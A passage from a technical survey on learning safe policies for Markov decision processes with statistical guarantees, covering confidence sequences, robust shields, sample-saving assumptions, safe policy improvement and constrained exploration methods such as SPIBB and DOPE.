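- uᵢ/q if the sample is a crash;
- (1 − uᵢ)/(1 − q) if it is not.

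The capital after n samples, M_n(q), is the product of these factors. It is a likelihood ratio because it compares how probable the data are under the player's predictions and under q. If q is the true crash probability, the expected value of each factor is

q · uᵢ/q + (1 − q) · (1 − uᵢ)/(1 − q) = uᵢ + 1 − uᵢ = 1

If q is the true value, the bets are fair, so no prediction method can make a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, if capital starts at 1, never becomes negative and changes only through fair bets, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the test rules out q once the capital reaches 20. The probability of ever ruling out the true value is therefore at most 5%, however long sampling continues. If q is wrong, good predictions eventually make the capital grow exponentially.

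Kueffner and colleagues use this test with several prediction methods. One of them predicts uᵢ by Laplace smoothing. After k crashes in n trials, the confidence set then has a simple form. It contains every q for which

(n + 1) · C(n, k) · qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > δ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Ding, Gandy and Hahn (2016), in *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests*, use the same sequence to decide whether an unknown probability is above or below a threshold. They sample until the interval no longer contains the threshold.

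For a crash limit of 5% at 95% confidence, this method compares with planned tests as follows.

| Crashes so far | Trials in a planned test | Trials with the confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 158 |
| 1 | 93 | 210 |
| 2 | 124 | 254 |

An engineer using planned tests has to choose one row before seeing any data. The confidence sequence allows an action that crashes during the first 158 trials to pass at trial 210 or later, while keeping the total error below 5%.

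The penalty for this flexibility shrinks as the sample grows. In the two-route example, with the same observed frequencies as before and 95% overall confidence, a robust planner could use the fast route on the following shares of trips.

| Samples per route | Sample size fixed in advance | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 77% | 74% |

The smoothed test's intervals shrink at the rate √((log n + log(1/δ)) / n). The best possible rate for a confidence sequence replaces log n with log log n. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that the law of the iterated logarithm rules out anything faster. Howard and colleagues achieve this rate with an explicit formula. For outcomes of 0 or 1, the half-width is

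0.85 · √((log log(2n) + 0.72 log(10.4/δ)) / n)

After 819,200 samples with δ = 0.05, this is 0.0024, about the same as for the best combination in the grid table, but valid after every sample. A faster rate is not always better in practice. All the intervals share the same total error probability, so a method that is tighter for very large samples has to be looser for smaller ones. Another of Howard and colleagues' methods kept its intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary fixed-sample intervals as the sample size grew 100,000-fold.

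### How many samples the new methods save

Kueffner and colleagues built confidence sequences into a program for unknown MDPs with known support. The program divides δ among the state-action pairs and gives each pair its own confidence sequence, which it updates whenever the learner samples that pair. It can therefore revise its results after every sample and direct further sampling to the most promising actions.

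The new ValueTest applies the likelihood-ratio test to the whole next-state distribution instead of to each transition separately, so it doesn't need to divide δ among the possible next states. In tests on single distributions, it was sometimes more precise than Clopper-Pearson intervals that used all of δ for one planned sample size.

The main evaluation covered models of network protocols, games and other systems, with between 62 and 345,120 states. Each method had to estimate, to a given precision and with 90% or 99% confidence, the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal. Each method had ten runs per model, limited to 120 seconds each. The score is the average number of samples relative to the best method on each model, so lower is better.

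| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ValueTest | 1.3 |
| Smoothed likelihood-ratio test for each transition | 1.5 |
| Repeated rounds, 1/i² spending, Clopper-Pearson | 5.9 |
| Repeated rounds, halving, Hoeffding | 22 |
| Corrected version of Ashok and colleagues' method | 50 |

The paper's headline figure of 50 times fewer samples comes from the last row and compares the older method with the best method for each model. Always using ValueTest takes about 38 times fewer samples than the older method. Much of the improvement does not require confidence sequences. Repeated rounds with 1/i² spending and Clopper-Pearson intervals already take about 8.5 times fewer samples than the older method, and ValueTest reduces the number by a further factor of about 4.5.

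The saving also varies widely between models. On a network protocol with 1,038 states, ValueTest needed about 21,000 samples and the older method 390,000. On a model with 62 states, ValueTest needed 400,000 and the older method 1.9 million. ValueTest timed out on one model, and the program sometimes had numerical problems, which the researchers handled by rounding conservatively.

### Sampling until a shield exists

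The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses Clopper-Pearson intervals for a fixed sample size. The planner cannot build the shield from too few samples, so an engineer might keep adding data until a shield exists and then deploy it.

Their result and that of Kueffner and colleagues together suggest that this procedure does not have the stated confidence, though neither paper makes this argument. The soundness theorem requires the uncertainty sets to contain the true probabilities, and the intervals ensure this with probability 1 − δ only at a sample size fixed in advance. Stopping when a shield first becomes possible favours data in which crashes happen to be rare, as with the repeated tests at the start of this section. Starting over with fresh data after each failure has the same problem. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false certificate, ten independent attempts have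 a 40% chance of producing at least one.

The engineer can fix the sample size and accept that there may be no shield, divide δ among a planned series of attempts, or use confidence sequences for the intervals. The shield's construction and safety proof stay the same in each case.

Dividing δ among several planned attempts adds relatively few samples in a large model, where δ is already divided among many transitions. For the warehouse model with 20,000 transitions, allowing five planned attempts raises Hoeffding's sample size from about 68,000 to 76,000 per state-action pair. A shield that the planner rebuilds during learning needs the same correction, because each rebuild is another check.

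Capping the total number of samples does no harm if the method issues no certificate when it runs out. A cap is necessary in practice because sampling may never lead to a decision about an action whose crash probability exactly equals the allowed limit. Ding and colleagues showed that their method stops in this case with probability at most δ.

An inspector who sees only the final data set may not be able to tell whether the engineer stopped at a planned sample size or when the results happened to look good. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that detecting the problem requires knowing how the data were collected. Medical research addresses this by requiring a plan in advance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, asks researchers to state in the trial protocol how they will handle repeated checks. A safety certificate based on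 samples would similarly need to include its stopping rule.

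## What reduces the number of samples needed?

So far, the planner has treated every transition probability as a separate unknown. Engineers usually know more about a system. They may know, for example, that two vehicles move independently or that a robot's wheels slip equally often in every aisle. A planner that uses such knowledge can reach the same guarantee with fewer samples, as long as the knowledge is correct.

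### Leaving out what does not affect safety

A safety abstraction is a smaller model that keeps only the features relevant to the safety rule. For Pacman, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues left out the coins, and the resulting model had 4,624 states. Collecting the samples requires only a simulator of the smaller model.

In the alternative media-streaming task, the agent observes the danger level, the buffer level and the time, which have 22 × 20 × 101 = 44,440 combinations. Removing the buffer level leaves 2,222. With 20,000 samples for each of the two actions in every state, this reduces the total from 1.8 billion samples to 89 million.

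Dropping features requires knowing that they do not influence how the remaining ones change. If the ghost chased Pacman more often when few coins were left, the observed frequencies would be averages over many coin patterns, and the true risk late in the game could be higher than any value in the uncertainty set.

An abstraction can also reduce the agent's reward. The near-optimality theorem for the robust shield applies only if the history of the smaller model determines the full history. The Pacman task meets this condition because Pacman's path shows which coins he has collected. The alternative media-streaming task does not, because packets enter and leave the buffer at random, so the theorem gives no bound on the reward lost there.

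### Using the transition graph

If the planner has the support of every action, it has the complete graph of possible transitions. Meggendorfer and colleagues use this graph to find probabilities that the planner doesn't need to estimate. An action with a single possible next state needs no samples, and one with two possible next states needs only one interval, as with the two routes.

Other reductions in the number of samples depend on what is being computed. For example, the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal is zero in any state with no path to the goal, and one in any state where some action leads there with certainty. The remaining transition probabilities in these states do not need to be estimated for this purpose.

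The same applies within an end component, a set of states where the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. For example, suppose a robot can move among three rooms without ever leaving them by accident. Even if its wheels often slip, it can eventually reach any of the three. The best chance of reaching the goal is therefore the same from every room, and the planner only has to estimate the transition probabilities of actions that lead out of them. This requires unlimited time, because the slip probabilities would matter if the robot had only 20 steps.

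The planner can also merge chains of transitions. Suppose a robot passes a door with probability 0.9 and then a ramp with probability 0.9, and the door is the only way to the ramp. The planner can estimate the product, 0.81, directly by recording how often the robot gets past both. If it estimated the two probabilities separately, it would need each to within about 0.0056 to get the product to within 0.01, which takes more than three times as many samples of each step.

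Larger regions can be merged in the same way, but the planner then needs a separate estimate for every combination of actions inside the region. Meggendorfer and colleagues found no larger region in their test models where merging would have saved samples.

To measure the savings, they collected samples for each of nine verification problems and computed an interval for the answer with the standard method based on Hoeffding's inequality. They then applied their own method to increasing amounts of the same data until its interval was at least as narrow.

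| Model and question | Interval width | Samples, standard method | Samples, improved method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol, disagreement | 0.34 | 5,520 | 754 | 7-fold |
| CSMA network protocol, all sent before a collision limit | 0.11 | 9,240 | 637 | 15-fold |
| FireWire, deadline | 0.08 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2-fold |
| Mars rover, k equals n | 0.56 | 77,400 | 41,662 | 2-fold |
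| Pacman, crash | 0.17 | 1,560 | 99 | 16-fold |
| Wireless network, collisions | 0.72 | 79,680 | 5,859 | 14-fold |
| Wireless network, deadline | 0.91 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14-fold |
| Zeroconf, correct address | 0.07 | 8,880 | 112 | 79-fold |
| Zeroconf, deadline | 0.04 | 61,140 | 455 | 134-fold |

These ratios include the benefit of better confidence intervals, so graph analysis alone saves less. Some of the comparisons also involve intervals too wide to be of much use. An interval of width 0.91 rules out almost no values of a probability, and even the Pacman interval is too wide to check a crash limit of 5%.

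If the support is unknown, the planner first has to learn it using an assumed minimum for the nonzero transition probabilities. The graph analysis is then only as reliable as that assumption.

### Pooling samples of equal transitions

Many systems repeat the same random event in different places. If two transitions are known to have the same probability, the planner can add their counts and compute a single interval. This technique, called parameter tying, also divides the error probability δ among fewer intervals.

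In the alternative media-streaming task, each action changes the danger level with the same probabilities at almost every level and time. With ten samples for each state and action, the planner could not certify any policy. If it treated these probabilities as equal, it could pool the samples into about 20,000 per action. Pooling would lower the upper bound on the probability that the slow action raises the danger level from about 0.95 to 0.41, slightly lower than the bound from 20,000 separate samples for every state and action.

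### Different probabilities with common causes

Pooling does not work if two probabilities are related but not equal. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The channels have unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂, and at each position the probability of successful communication is

v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂

The planner knows the coefficients v₁ and v₂, which depend on the position. A confidence interval from l to u at one position therefore limits both reliabilities through l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u, which is a band on a graph of θ₁ against θ₂. If all the intervals are correct, the true pair lies in the intersection of all the bands, so the guarantee keeps its original confidence.

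Suppose the rover has collected data at two positions:

- at position A, 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ is between 0.70 and 0.80;
- at position B, 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ is between 0.50 and 0.60.

Adding the two conditions shows that θ₁ + θ₂ is between 1.20 and 1.40. The probability at a third position C is 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, so it must be between 0.60 and 0.70. The planner gets this interval without any samples from C. If it treated the positions as unrelated, the interval would run from 0 to 1.

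The resulting uncertainty set is not rectangular, because the same two reliabilities affect every position. To keep the problem solvable, Schnitzer and colleagues replace it with a larger rectangular set, of which they compare three versions:

- **Per action:** nature can choose a different pair of reliabilities from the region for each state and action. This is the tightest version, but each step of the calculation requires solving a linear program, unless the region has few enough corners to list.
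- **Per expression:** the planner finds the lowest and highest value of each distinct formula, such as 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, over the region. This takes two linear programs per formula, and the result is an ordinary interval MDP.
- **Per parameter:** the planner finds the lowest and highest value of each reliability and then treats the reliabilities as independent. This takes only two linear programs per parameter.

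In the example, the per-expression interval for C is 0.60 to 0.70, while the per-parameter interval is 0.57 to 0.73. The per-parameter interval can even be wider than the measured one. For position A, it is 0.67 to 0.83, while the measured interval was 0.70 to 0.80.

The researchers sampled 100,000 trajectories from each model and computed 99.9% confidence bounds on the value of the truly optimal policy. The baseline already pooled equal transitions.

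| Problem | Pooling only | Per parameter | Per expression | Per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover on a 50 × 50 grid, success probability | 0 to 0.797 | 0.177 to 0.833 | 0.488 to 0.515 | over 2 hours |
| Aircraft avoidance, smallest model, success probability | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.618 to 0.828 | 0.719 to 0.767 | 0.725 to 0.761 |
| Customer engagement with 100 levels, cost | 38.4 to 49.3 | 16.6 to 5,422 | 39.8 to 45.0 | 39.8 to 45.0 |
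| Two betting games over 20 rounds, final money | 13 to 110 | 25.4 to 31.7 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

The per-expression version is usually the best compromise between running time and precision. On the rover problem it took 115 seconds, compared with 92 for pooling alone, and produced a precise interval where pooling alone produced an almost useless one. It failed on the largest betting problem, which has about 185,000 distinct formulas. In a second experiment, where the learner chose its own samples, the per-action version needed as few as a tenth as many trajectories as pooling alone to certify the same performance.

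The planner needs the formulas, but not the parameter values. A wrong formula sometimes leaves the bands with no point in common. If the formulas are correct, this happens with probability at most δ, so it is evidence against them. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend returning to the original intervals in that case. If the pooled transitions might not have been equal either, these intervals must come from unpooled counts.

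Other errors go undetected. If local interference reduced the true probability of successful communication at C to 0.3, the data from A and B would still be consistent with each other, and the planner's lower bound for C would still be 0.6.

### Components that change independently

In a factored MDP, the state has several parts that change independently of one another, given the current state and action. The probability of the next state is therefore the product of one probability for each part. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) learns uncertainty sets for each part's distribution instead of for the distribution over whole states.

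One example is a ring of ten computers, each either running or failed. An administrator can repair one computer per step or do nothing, and a computer is more likely to fail if a neighbour has failed. Treated as a single model, this system has 1,024 states and 11 actions, which gives 11,264 distributions to learn, each over up to 1,024 next states. In a factored model, each computer's next state depends only on its own state, its two neighbours' states and whether the administrator repairs it. This leaves at most 16 two-outcome distributions per computer, or 160 in total, and every step provides a sample for ten of them.

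The difficulty is to find the worst case. Suppose one aircraft climbs with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.6, and another with a probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, multiplies the bounds:

| Outcome | Probability | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both climb | pq | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Only the first climbs | p(1 − q) | 0.14 to 0.54 |
| Only the second climbs | (1 − p)q | 0.04 to 0.24 |
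| Neither climbs | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0.28 to 0.72 |

These bounds let nature choose the distribution 0.18, 0.14, 0.24, 0.44, which no real pair of aircraft could produce. Both aircraft climb with probability 0.18 only if p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, and the other three probabilities are then 0.42, 0.12 and 0.28.

Schnitzer and colleagues exclude many of these combinations with McCormick envelopes, which are linear inequalities that enclose a product. For example, p − 0.2 and q − 0.1 cannot be negative, so neither can their product. Writing h for pq and multiplying out gives

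h ≥ 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02

The other combinations of bounds give three similar inequalities, and the inner problem then becomes a linear program. In tests on seven domains, its result matched the exact worst case to the reported precision, while interval arithmetic was off by 8% to 36%. On the aircraft problem, the exact method took 42 minutes, McCormick envelopes 44 seconds and interval arithmetic 6 seconds.

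On a smaller aircraft problem, learning without the factored structure needed a million trajectories to reach a certain performance guarantee. Factored learning needed 100,000 with interval arithmetic and 60,000 with McCormick envelopes, the latter about 17 times fewer. The learner used earlier results to choose where to sample next, so the stated 99.99% confidence would strictly require intervals that allow for this, such as confidence sequences.

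The planner needs correct information about which parts depend on which. If two aircraft react to the same gust of wind, their movements are not independent, and multiplying their separate probabilities can greatly underestimate the chance that they move towards each other.

### Intervals or L1 balls

The shape of the uncertainty set also affects how much data the planner needs. For an L1 ball, which limits the total absolute difference from the observed distribution, a standard radius with k possible next states and n samples is

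√(2 ln((2ᵏ − 2)/τ) / n)

where τ is the error probability for the whole distribution. With two next states, the L1 ball is identical to Hoeffding's interval. With more, the range it allows for any single probability is wider than Hoeffding's at the same τ.

L1 balls are therefore a poor choice for rare crashes. Suppose an action has five possible next states, one of which is a crash, and 10 of 1,000 samples are crashes. At 95% confidence for the whole distribution, the L1 ball allows a crash probability of up to 0.067, while Clopper-Pearson intervals allow up to about 0.021.

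The L1 ball can give a tighter bound than the intervals when the danger is spread over many next states. Suppose ten next states each occur in 100 of 1,000 samples, and five of them are dangerous. The intervals allow all five estimates to be too low at once, so the total probability of danger could be as high as 0.62. The L1 ball limits the total error, which caps that probability at 0.57.

Intervals consistently did better than L1 balls in the factored experiments. On the aircraft problem, L1 balls needed 300,000 trajectories to reach the guarantee that intervals reached with 60,000 to 100,000. Choosing between the two shapes requires no additional assumption about the system, but the planner has to choose before seeing the data or divide δ between them.

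### Bayesian sets

A Bayesian planner starts with a prior, a distribution describing which transition probabilities are plausible before any data arrive. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) updates this prior with the data and draws 1,000 plausible distributions for each state and action. Its first method uses the smallest L1 ball around their average that contains all but a fraction δ/(|S||A|) of them.

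Their second method, RSVF, makes the sets smaller still. A set that contains the true distribution protects every possible policy at once, but only the policy the planner ends up using needs protection. RSVF therefore solves the robust MDP, checks whether the sets are pessimistic enough for the resulting value function, and adjusts them if they are not, repeating until the check succeeds. The loop may never end, in which case the planner can use the first method's sets instead.

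Petrik and Russell tested how closely each method could bound the reward at 95% confidence. In a single-step problem with five next states and a uniform prior, the first Bayesian method gave tighter bounds than an L1 ball based on Hoeffding's inequality, and RSVF's were tighter still. RSVF's bound was wrong in about 5% of data sets, as intended, while the other two methods' bounds were wrong in none. On RiverSwim, a standard test problem, the first method was only slightly better than the Hoeffding set because the prior contained little information. Its advantage was larger in a population growth model, where the prior included the form of the growth equation.

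The Bayesian guarantee, unlike a PAC guarantee, treats the data as fixed and the transition probabilities as random, so the stated confidence is correct only if the prior is correct. The researchers drew the true probabilities in the single-step tests from the prior, so these tests do not show what happens when the prior is wrong.

A prior belief that crashes are rare can reduce the number of samples needed. In the two-route example, suppose an engineer uses a prior equivalent to 98 imaginary crash-free trips. After 100 real trips, a route passes the 5% limit at 95% confidence if it has had at most four crashes. Without a prior, a one-sided test would allow at most one.

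| Route | True crash probability | Passes without a prior | Passes with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 74% of data sets | 99.7% |
| Fast | 6% | 1.5% | 28% |

The prior makes the safe route much easier to certify, but the unsafe route is now falsely certified in 28% of data sets instead of at most 5%. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a particular prior for Markov systems in general.

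### Assumptions in place of data

Each of these methods, except the choice between intervals and L1 balls, replaces data with an assumption. Suppose a warehouse robot makes the same kind of turn in 50 places. If all the turns are equally risky, 299 crash-free trials in total are enough to show at 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 1%. Without this assumption, each turn needs 688 crash-free trials, or 34,400 in total.

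If the assumption that all turns share one crash rate is false, δ no longer limits the chance of a false certificate. Suppose one of the 50 turns has a worn floor and a crash rate of 6%, while the others have a rate of 0.1%. With 100 trials per turn, the pooled data would contain about 11 crashes in 5,000 trials, which gives an upper bound of 0.36% for every turn. Ten times as much data would lower the bound to about 0.26%, even further below the worn turn's true rate.

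In this case, the engineer could find the mistake by checking where the crashes happened, because about half of them would be at the same turn. This works only because the robot sampled every turn. If it had never tried the worn turn, nothing in the data would contradict the assumption.

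## Can the samples be collected safely?

In the two-route example, a robust planner could certify a useful policy with 1,000 samples per route. If the robot collects these samples by driving, it will crash about 70 times. With 100,000 samples per route, it will crash about 7,000 times. The robust shield avoids this problem because its samples come from a simulator, which can try any action in any state without harm. But a simulator with the right crash probabilities often doesn't exist, and building one may require the same real-world data.

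Without a simulator, an engineer can learn from records of a policy already in use, let the robot explore under a safety limit, or let it explore only places it can return from.

### Improving on a logged policy

Hospitals, shops and factories already follow some policy and keep records of the results. *Safe policy improvement* uses these records to find a better policy without further experiments. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a new policy safe if its expected return is guaranteed to be at least as high as that of the old policy, called the baseline.

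A test that compares the worst plausible return of the new policy with the best plausible return of the baseline can reject policies that are certain to be better. Suppose both policies pass through a state worth either 10 or −10, and nobody knows which. The new policy earns 1 more on the way there, so its return is 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. The test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better by 1 in both cases.

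Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies within the same model. They look for the policy π that maximises

min over plausible models M of [return of π in M − return of the baseline in M]

The baseline scores 0, so the best score is never negative. If the true model is in the uncertainty set, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. The best policy may be randomized. For example, if one change gains 1 in model A and nothing in model B, and another does the reverse, choosing between them with a fair coin toss gains 0.5 on average in both models.

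However, Petrik and colleagues proved that even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard, although their uncertainty sets are rectangular. The worst model is the one that most lowers the new policy's return relative to the baseline's, and a transition that is bad for one policy may be bad for both. The worst cases for individual states therefore don't combine into the worst case for the whole problem.

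Their approximate algorithm treats the estimated transitions of the baseline's own actions as exact, since most of the data come from these actions. In a simulated problem about website customers, averaged over 40 runs, it improved on the baseline even with few samples, while planning on maximum-likelihood estimates was sometimes much worse than the baseline. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that the algorithm's assumption is very restrictive. If the baseline takes every action at least sometimes, the algorithm treats every estimate as exact and becomes ordinary maximum-likelihood planning.

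### Falling back on the baseline when data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues use a simpler rule, called SPIBB. The planner counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. The planner can divide the remaining probability among the other actions to maximize the estimated return.

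For example, suppose the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third has only four samples. With a threshold of 20 samples, the new policy keeps the third action at 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to whichever of the first two looks better. A variant of the rule lets the planner choose the third action less often than the baseline does. This variant has no proof of safety but did better in most of the experiments.

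The proof for the original rule guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the new policy's return is at most ζ below the baseline's. A sufficient threshold is

32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

where V is the largest possible return in absolute value. The term 2^|S|, which again counts the possible sets of next states, makes the threshold grow in proportion to the number of states.

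*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduced this growth to a logarithm. Its proof replaces each transition with a chain of yes-or-no questions. If an action has four possible next states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first question is whether the process moves to the first state, which has probability 0.4. If it doesn't, the next question is whether it moves to the second, which now has probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so 2^|S| becomes 2². The chain adds states, but their number appears only inside the logarithm, which becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ). Only the proof uses this larger model, so the planner never has to build it.

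Wienhöft and colleagues lower the threshold further with an interval from the Beta distribution, assuming a uniform prior for the transition probabilities. The table gives the threshold for each state-action pair when there are four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1.

| States | Original SPIBB | Yes-or-no questions | With Beta intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 12 million |
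| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million | 22 million |

At 100 states, the formulas give a five-fold reduction in samples from the yes-or-no questions, not the ten-fold reduction that the paper mentions. Wienhöft and colleagues call even the reduced sample numbers infeasible in practice.

Users therefore choose the threshold by trial and error. Laroche and colleagues mostly used values between 5 and 20. With a threshold of 20 and 25 states, the formula allows a loss of about 126 on a task where no policy can earn more than 1. That guarantee is too loose to be useful, so the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

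Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for a 5 × 5 grid in which the baseline earned 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. Maximum-likelihood planning fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large data sets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two samples of them, and a lucky sample made such an action look excellent. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was safe even in the worst 1% of runs and came close to the best return on large data sets.

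Robust planning did even worse than maximum-likelihood planning in this test. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where there was the most data, and never went to the goal. They maximised the worst-case reward, and leaving a well-known area seemed to lower it. The robust shield doesn't have this problem in the same form, because it uses the worst case only for the safety limit.

In Wienhöft and colleagues' experiments, the lower thresholds let the planner change the baseline sooner. On the same grid, the policies computed using Beta intervals began to improve with about half the data standard SPIBB needed.

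### Why a safe improvement can break a crash limit

A guarantee relative to the baseline is weaker than a limit on crashes. Suppose the logged policy takes each of the two routes half the time, earning 8 with a crash probability of 3.5%. Always taking the fast route earns 10, so it is a safe improvement by this definition, but its crash probability of 6% exceeds the 5% limit. If the logged policy already exceeds the limit, a new policy can do the same and still count as safe.

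An engineer could define the return as minus the crash probability. Under the guarantee, the new policy would then crash at most ζ more often than the baseline, which is enough if the baseline is at least ζ below the limit. But the planner would no longer optimize for reward. A log also has little information about actions that the baseline avoids, so finding out whether one of them is safe requires new samples.

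### Optimism leads to early violations

Online learning methods often rely on optimism. Before each trip, the learner picks a policy together with the most favourable model that the data still allow. This works well for reward because an unfamiliar action either earns the high reward the model predicts or produces data that correct the model.

With a safety limit, the same rule leads a robot to treat an unknown risk as zero. Suppose the robot knows from long experience that the slow route has a crash probability of 1%, but it has never taken the fast route. The most favourable model has no crashes on the fast route, so an optimistic robot takes it on every trip and has a crash probability of 6%.

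A pessimistic robot assumes that the fast route may crash every time. It can still try it with a small probability x if

0.01(1 − x) + 1 · x ≤ 0.05

This allows the fast route to be tried on about 4% of trips, because the slow route has a slack of 0.04. The table continues the example, using the same kind of interval as for the robust planner and observed frequencies equal to the true ones. Each policy's true crash probability is in brackets.

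| Fast trips so far | Interval for the fast route | Share of fast trips, optimistic | Share of fast trips, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 100% (6.0%) | 4% (1.2%) |
| 100 | 0.02 to 0.136 | 100% (6.0%) | 32% (2.6%) |
| 1,000 | 0.044 to 0.079 | 100% (6.0%) | 58% (3.9%) |
| 10,000 | 0.055 to 0.066 | 89% (5.5%) | 72% (4.6%) |

The optimistic robot breaks the limit at every stage. The pessimistic robot never does, but it needs about 2,500 trips to collect its first 100 samples of the fast route. Because these checks are repeated, the intervals would have to be somewhat wider than those in the table for the guarantee to hold.

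### Pessimism about cost, optimism about the rest

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, apply this idea to constrained MDPs with trips of H steps and a limit b on the expected cost. Their learner starts with a known baseline policy whose expected cost b₀ is below b. Before each trip, it does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs, and computes an interval for each.
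2. It adds a penalty to the cost of every state-action pair. The penalty is the possible error in the cost itself plus H times the summed half-widths of the pair's transition intervals, so it is largest for pairs with few samples.
3. It adds a bonus to the reward of the same pairs, to encourage exploration.
4. It chooses the policy and the plausible model that together give the highest adjusted reward while keeping the adjusted cost at or below b.

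In the early trips, the penalties are so large that the problem in step 4 may have no solution. The learner therefore uses the baseline policy for a fixed number of trips at the start.

The transition penalty keeps the policy safe even though step 4 chooses a favourable model. If ε is the expected total of the transition penalties along a trip, the policy's cost in the true model is at most ε higher than in the chosen model. The limit in step 4 already includes ε, so the true cost stays at or below b. The intervals remain valid through repeated updates because the method divides δ among all the planned trips.

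With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy the learner uses meets the cost limit, including during training. Most sample-size results for constrained MDPs guarantee this only for the final policy. Even when every policy meets the limit, a robot with a crash limit of 5% may crash on 50 of its first 1,000 training trips.

Bura and colleagues measure the price of safety by the *regret*, which is the total reward lost over K trips compared with always using the best safe policy. Ignoring logarithms and constants, it is at most

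|S|H³√(|A|K) / (b − b₀)

for large K. The total grows with √K, so with four times as many trips, the average loss per trip falls by half. The slack b − b₀ is in the denominator for the reason seen in the two-route example: a baseline close to the limit leaves little room for trying anything else.

The opening phase can be very long, on the order of |S|²|A|H⁴/(b − b₀)² trips. With 10 states, four actions, trips of 10 steps and a slack of 0.04, this is 2.5 billion trips, ignoring logarithms and constants. A baseline with a 1% chance of crashing per trip would crash 25 million times. The phase can be shorter when the constraint limits a quantity on a larger scale, such as minutes of battery use, because the slack can then be several units.

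Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a small version of the media-streaming task, in which the agent could use the fast action an average of at most 5 times in 10 steps. The baseline policy used only a fifth of this allowance. Over 20 runs, the optimistic method of Efroni and colleagues clearly exceeded the limit, while DOPE did not. An earlier method, OptPess-LP, also met the limit, but it is not optimistic about the transition model and stayed with the baseline policy for a long time. Less cautious baselines lowered DOPE's regret only moderately, so the choice of baseline was not crucial in these tests.

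### Reaching a goal without entering an unsafe area

Some tasks end when the agent reaches a goal, so a cost limit over a fixed number of steps doesn't fit them. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026) study such tasks in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*. The probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal must be at most p. The agent can leave an unsafe state and continue, as when a robot briefly enters a forbidden area.

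Their learner requires only one sufficiently safe action in each state from which the agent could enter the unsafe area, rather than a complete baseline policy. If every trip ends within T steps, the risk of this action must be at most p/T per step. By the union bound, always choosing it then keeps the risk of the whole trip at or below p. With p = 0.05 and T = 10, the limit is 0.005 per step. The method also requires a known T, so it doesn't apply to tasks such as the icy ramp, where the robot can slide back any number of times.

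The first of their two algorithms, pSRL, is similar to DOPE. It adds penalties to the estimated risk, gives a bonus to unfamiliar actions and uses the baseline whenever its planning problem has no solution. That problem is a linear program, so a tiny change in the estimates can move the solution to a different corner of the feasible region. The policy and its reward can therefore vary greatly from one trip to the next.

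The other algorithm, ER-pSRL, replaces the bonus with an entropy term that rewards spreading visits over more state-action pairs, most strongly where data are scarce. With this term, the solution changes smoothly with the estimates. Both algorithms have the same safety constraints, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ, all of their policies meet the limit.

The table compares the bounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The reach-avoid bounds are for a different problem, so the powers of H and T are not directly comparable. Here p₀ is the baseline's probability of entering an unsafe state.

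| Method | Total reward lost over K trips | Total cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | \|S\|H²√(\|A\|K) | \|S\|H²√(\|A\|K) |
| OptPess-LP | H³√(\|S\|³\|A\|K) / (b − b₀) | 0 |
| DOPE | \|S\|H³√(\|A\|K) / (b − b₀) | 0 |
| pSRL | \|S\|√(\|A\|T³K) / (p − p₀) | 0 |
| ER-pSRL | \|S\|√(\|A\|T³K) | 0 |

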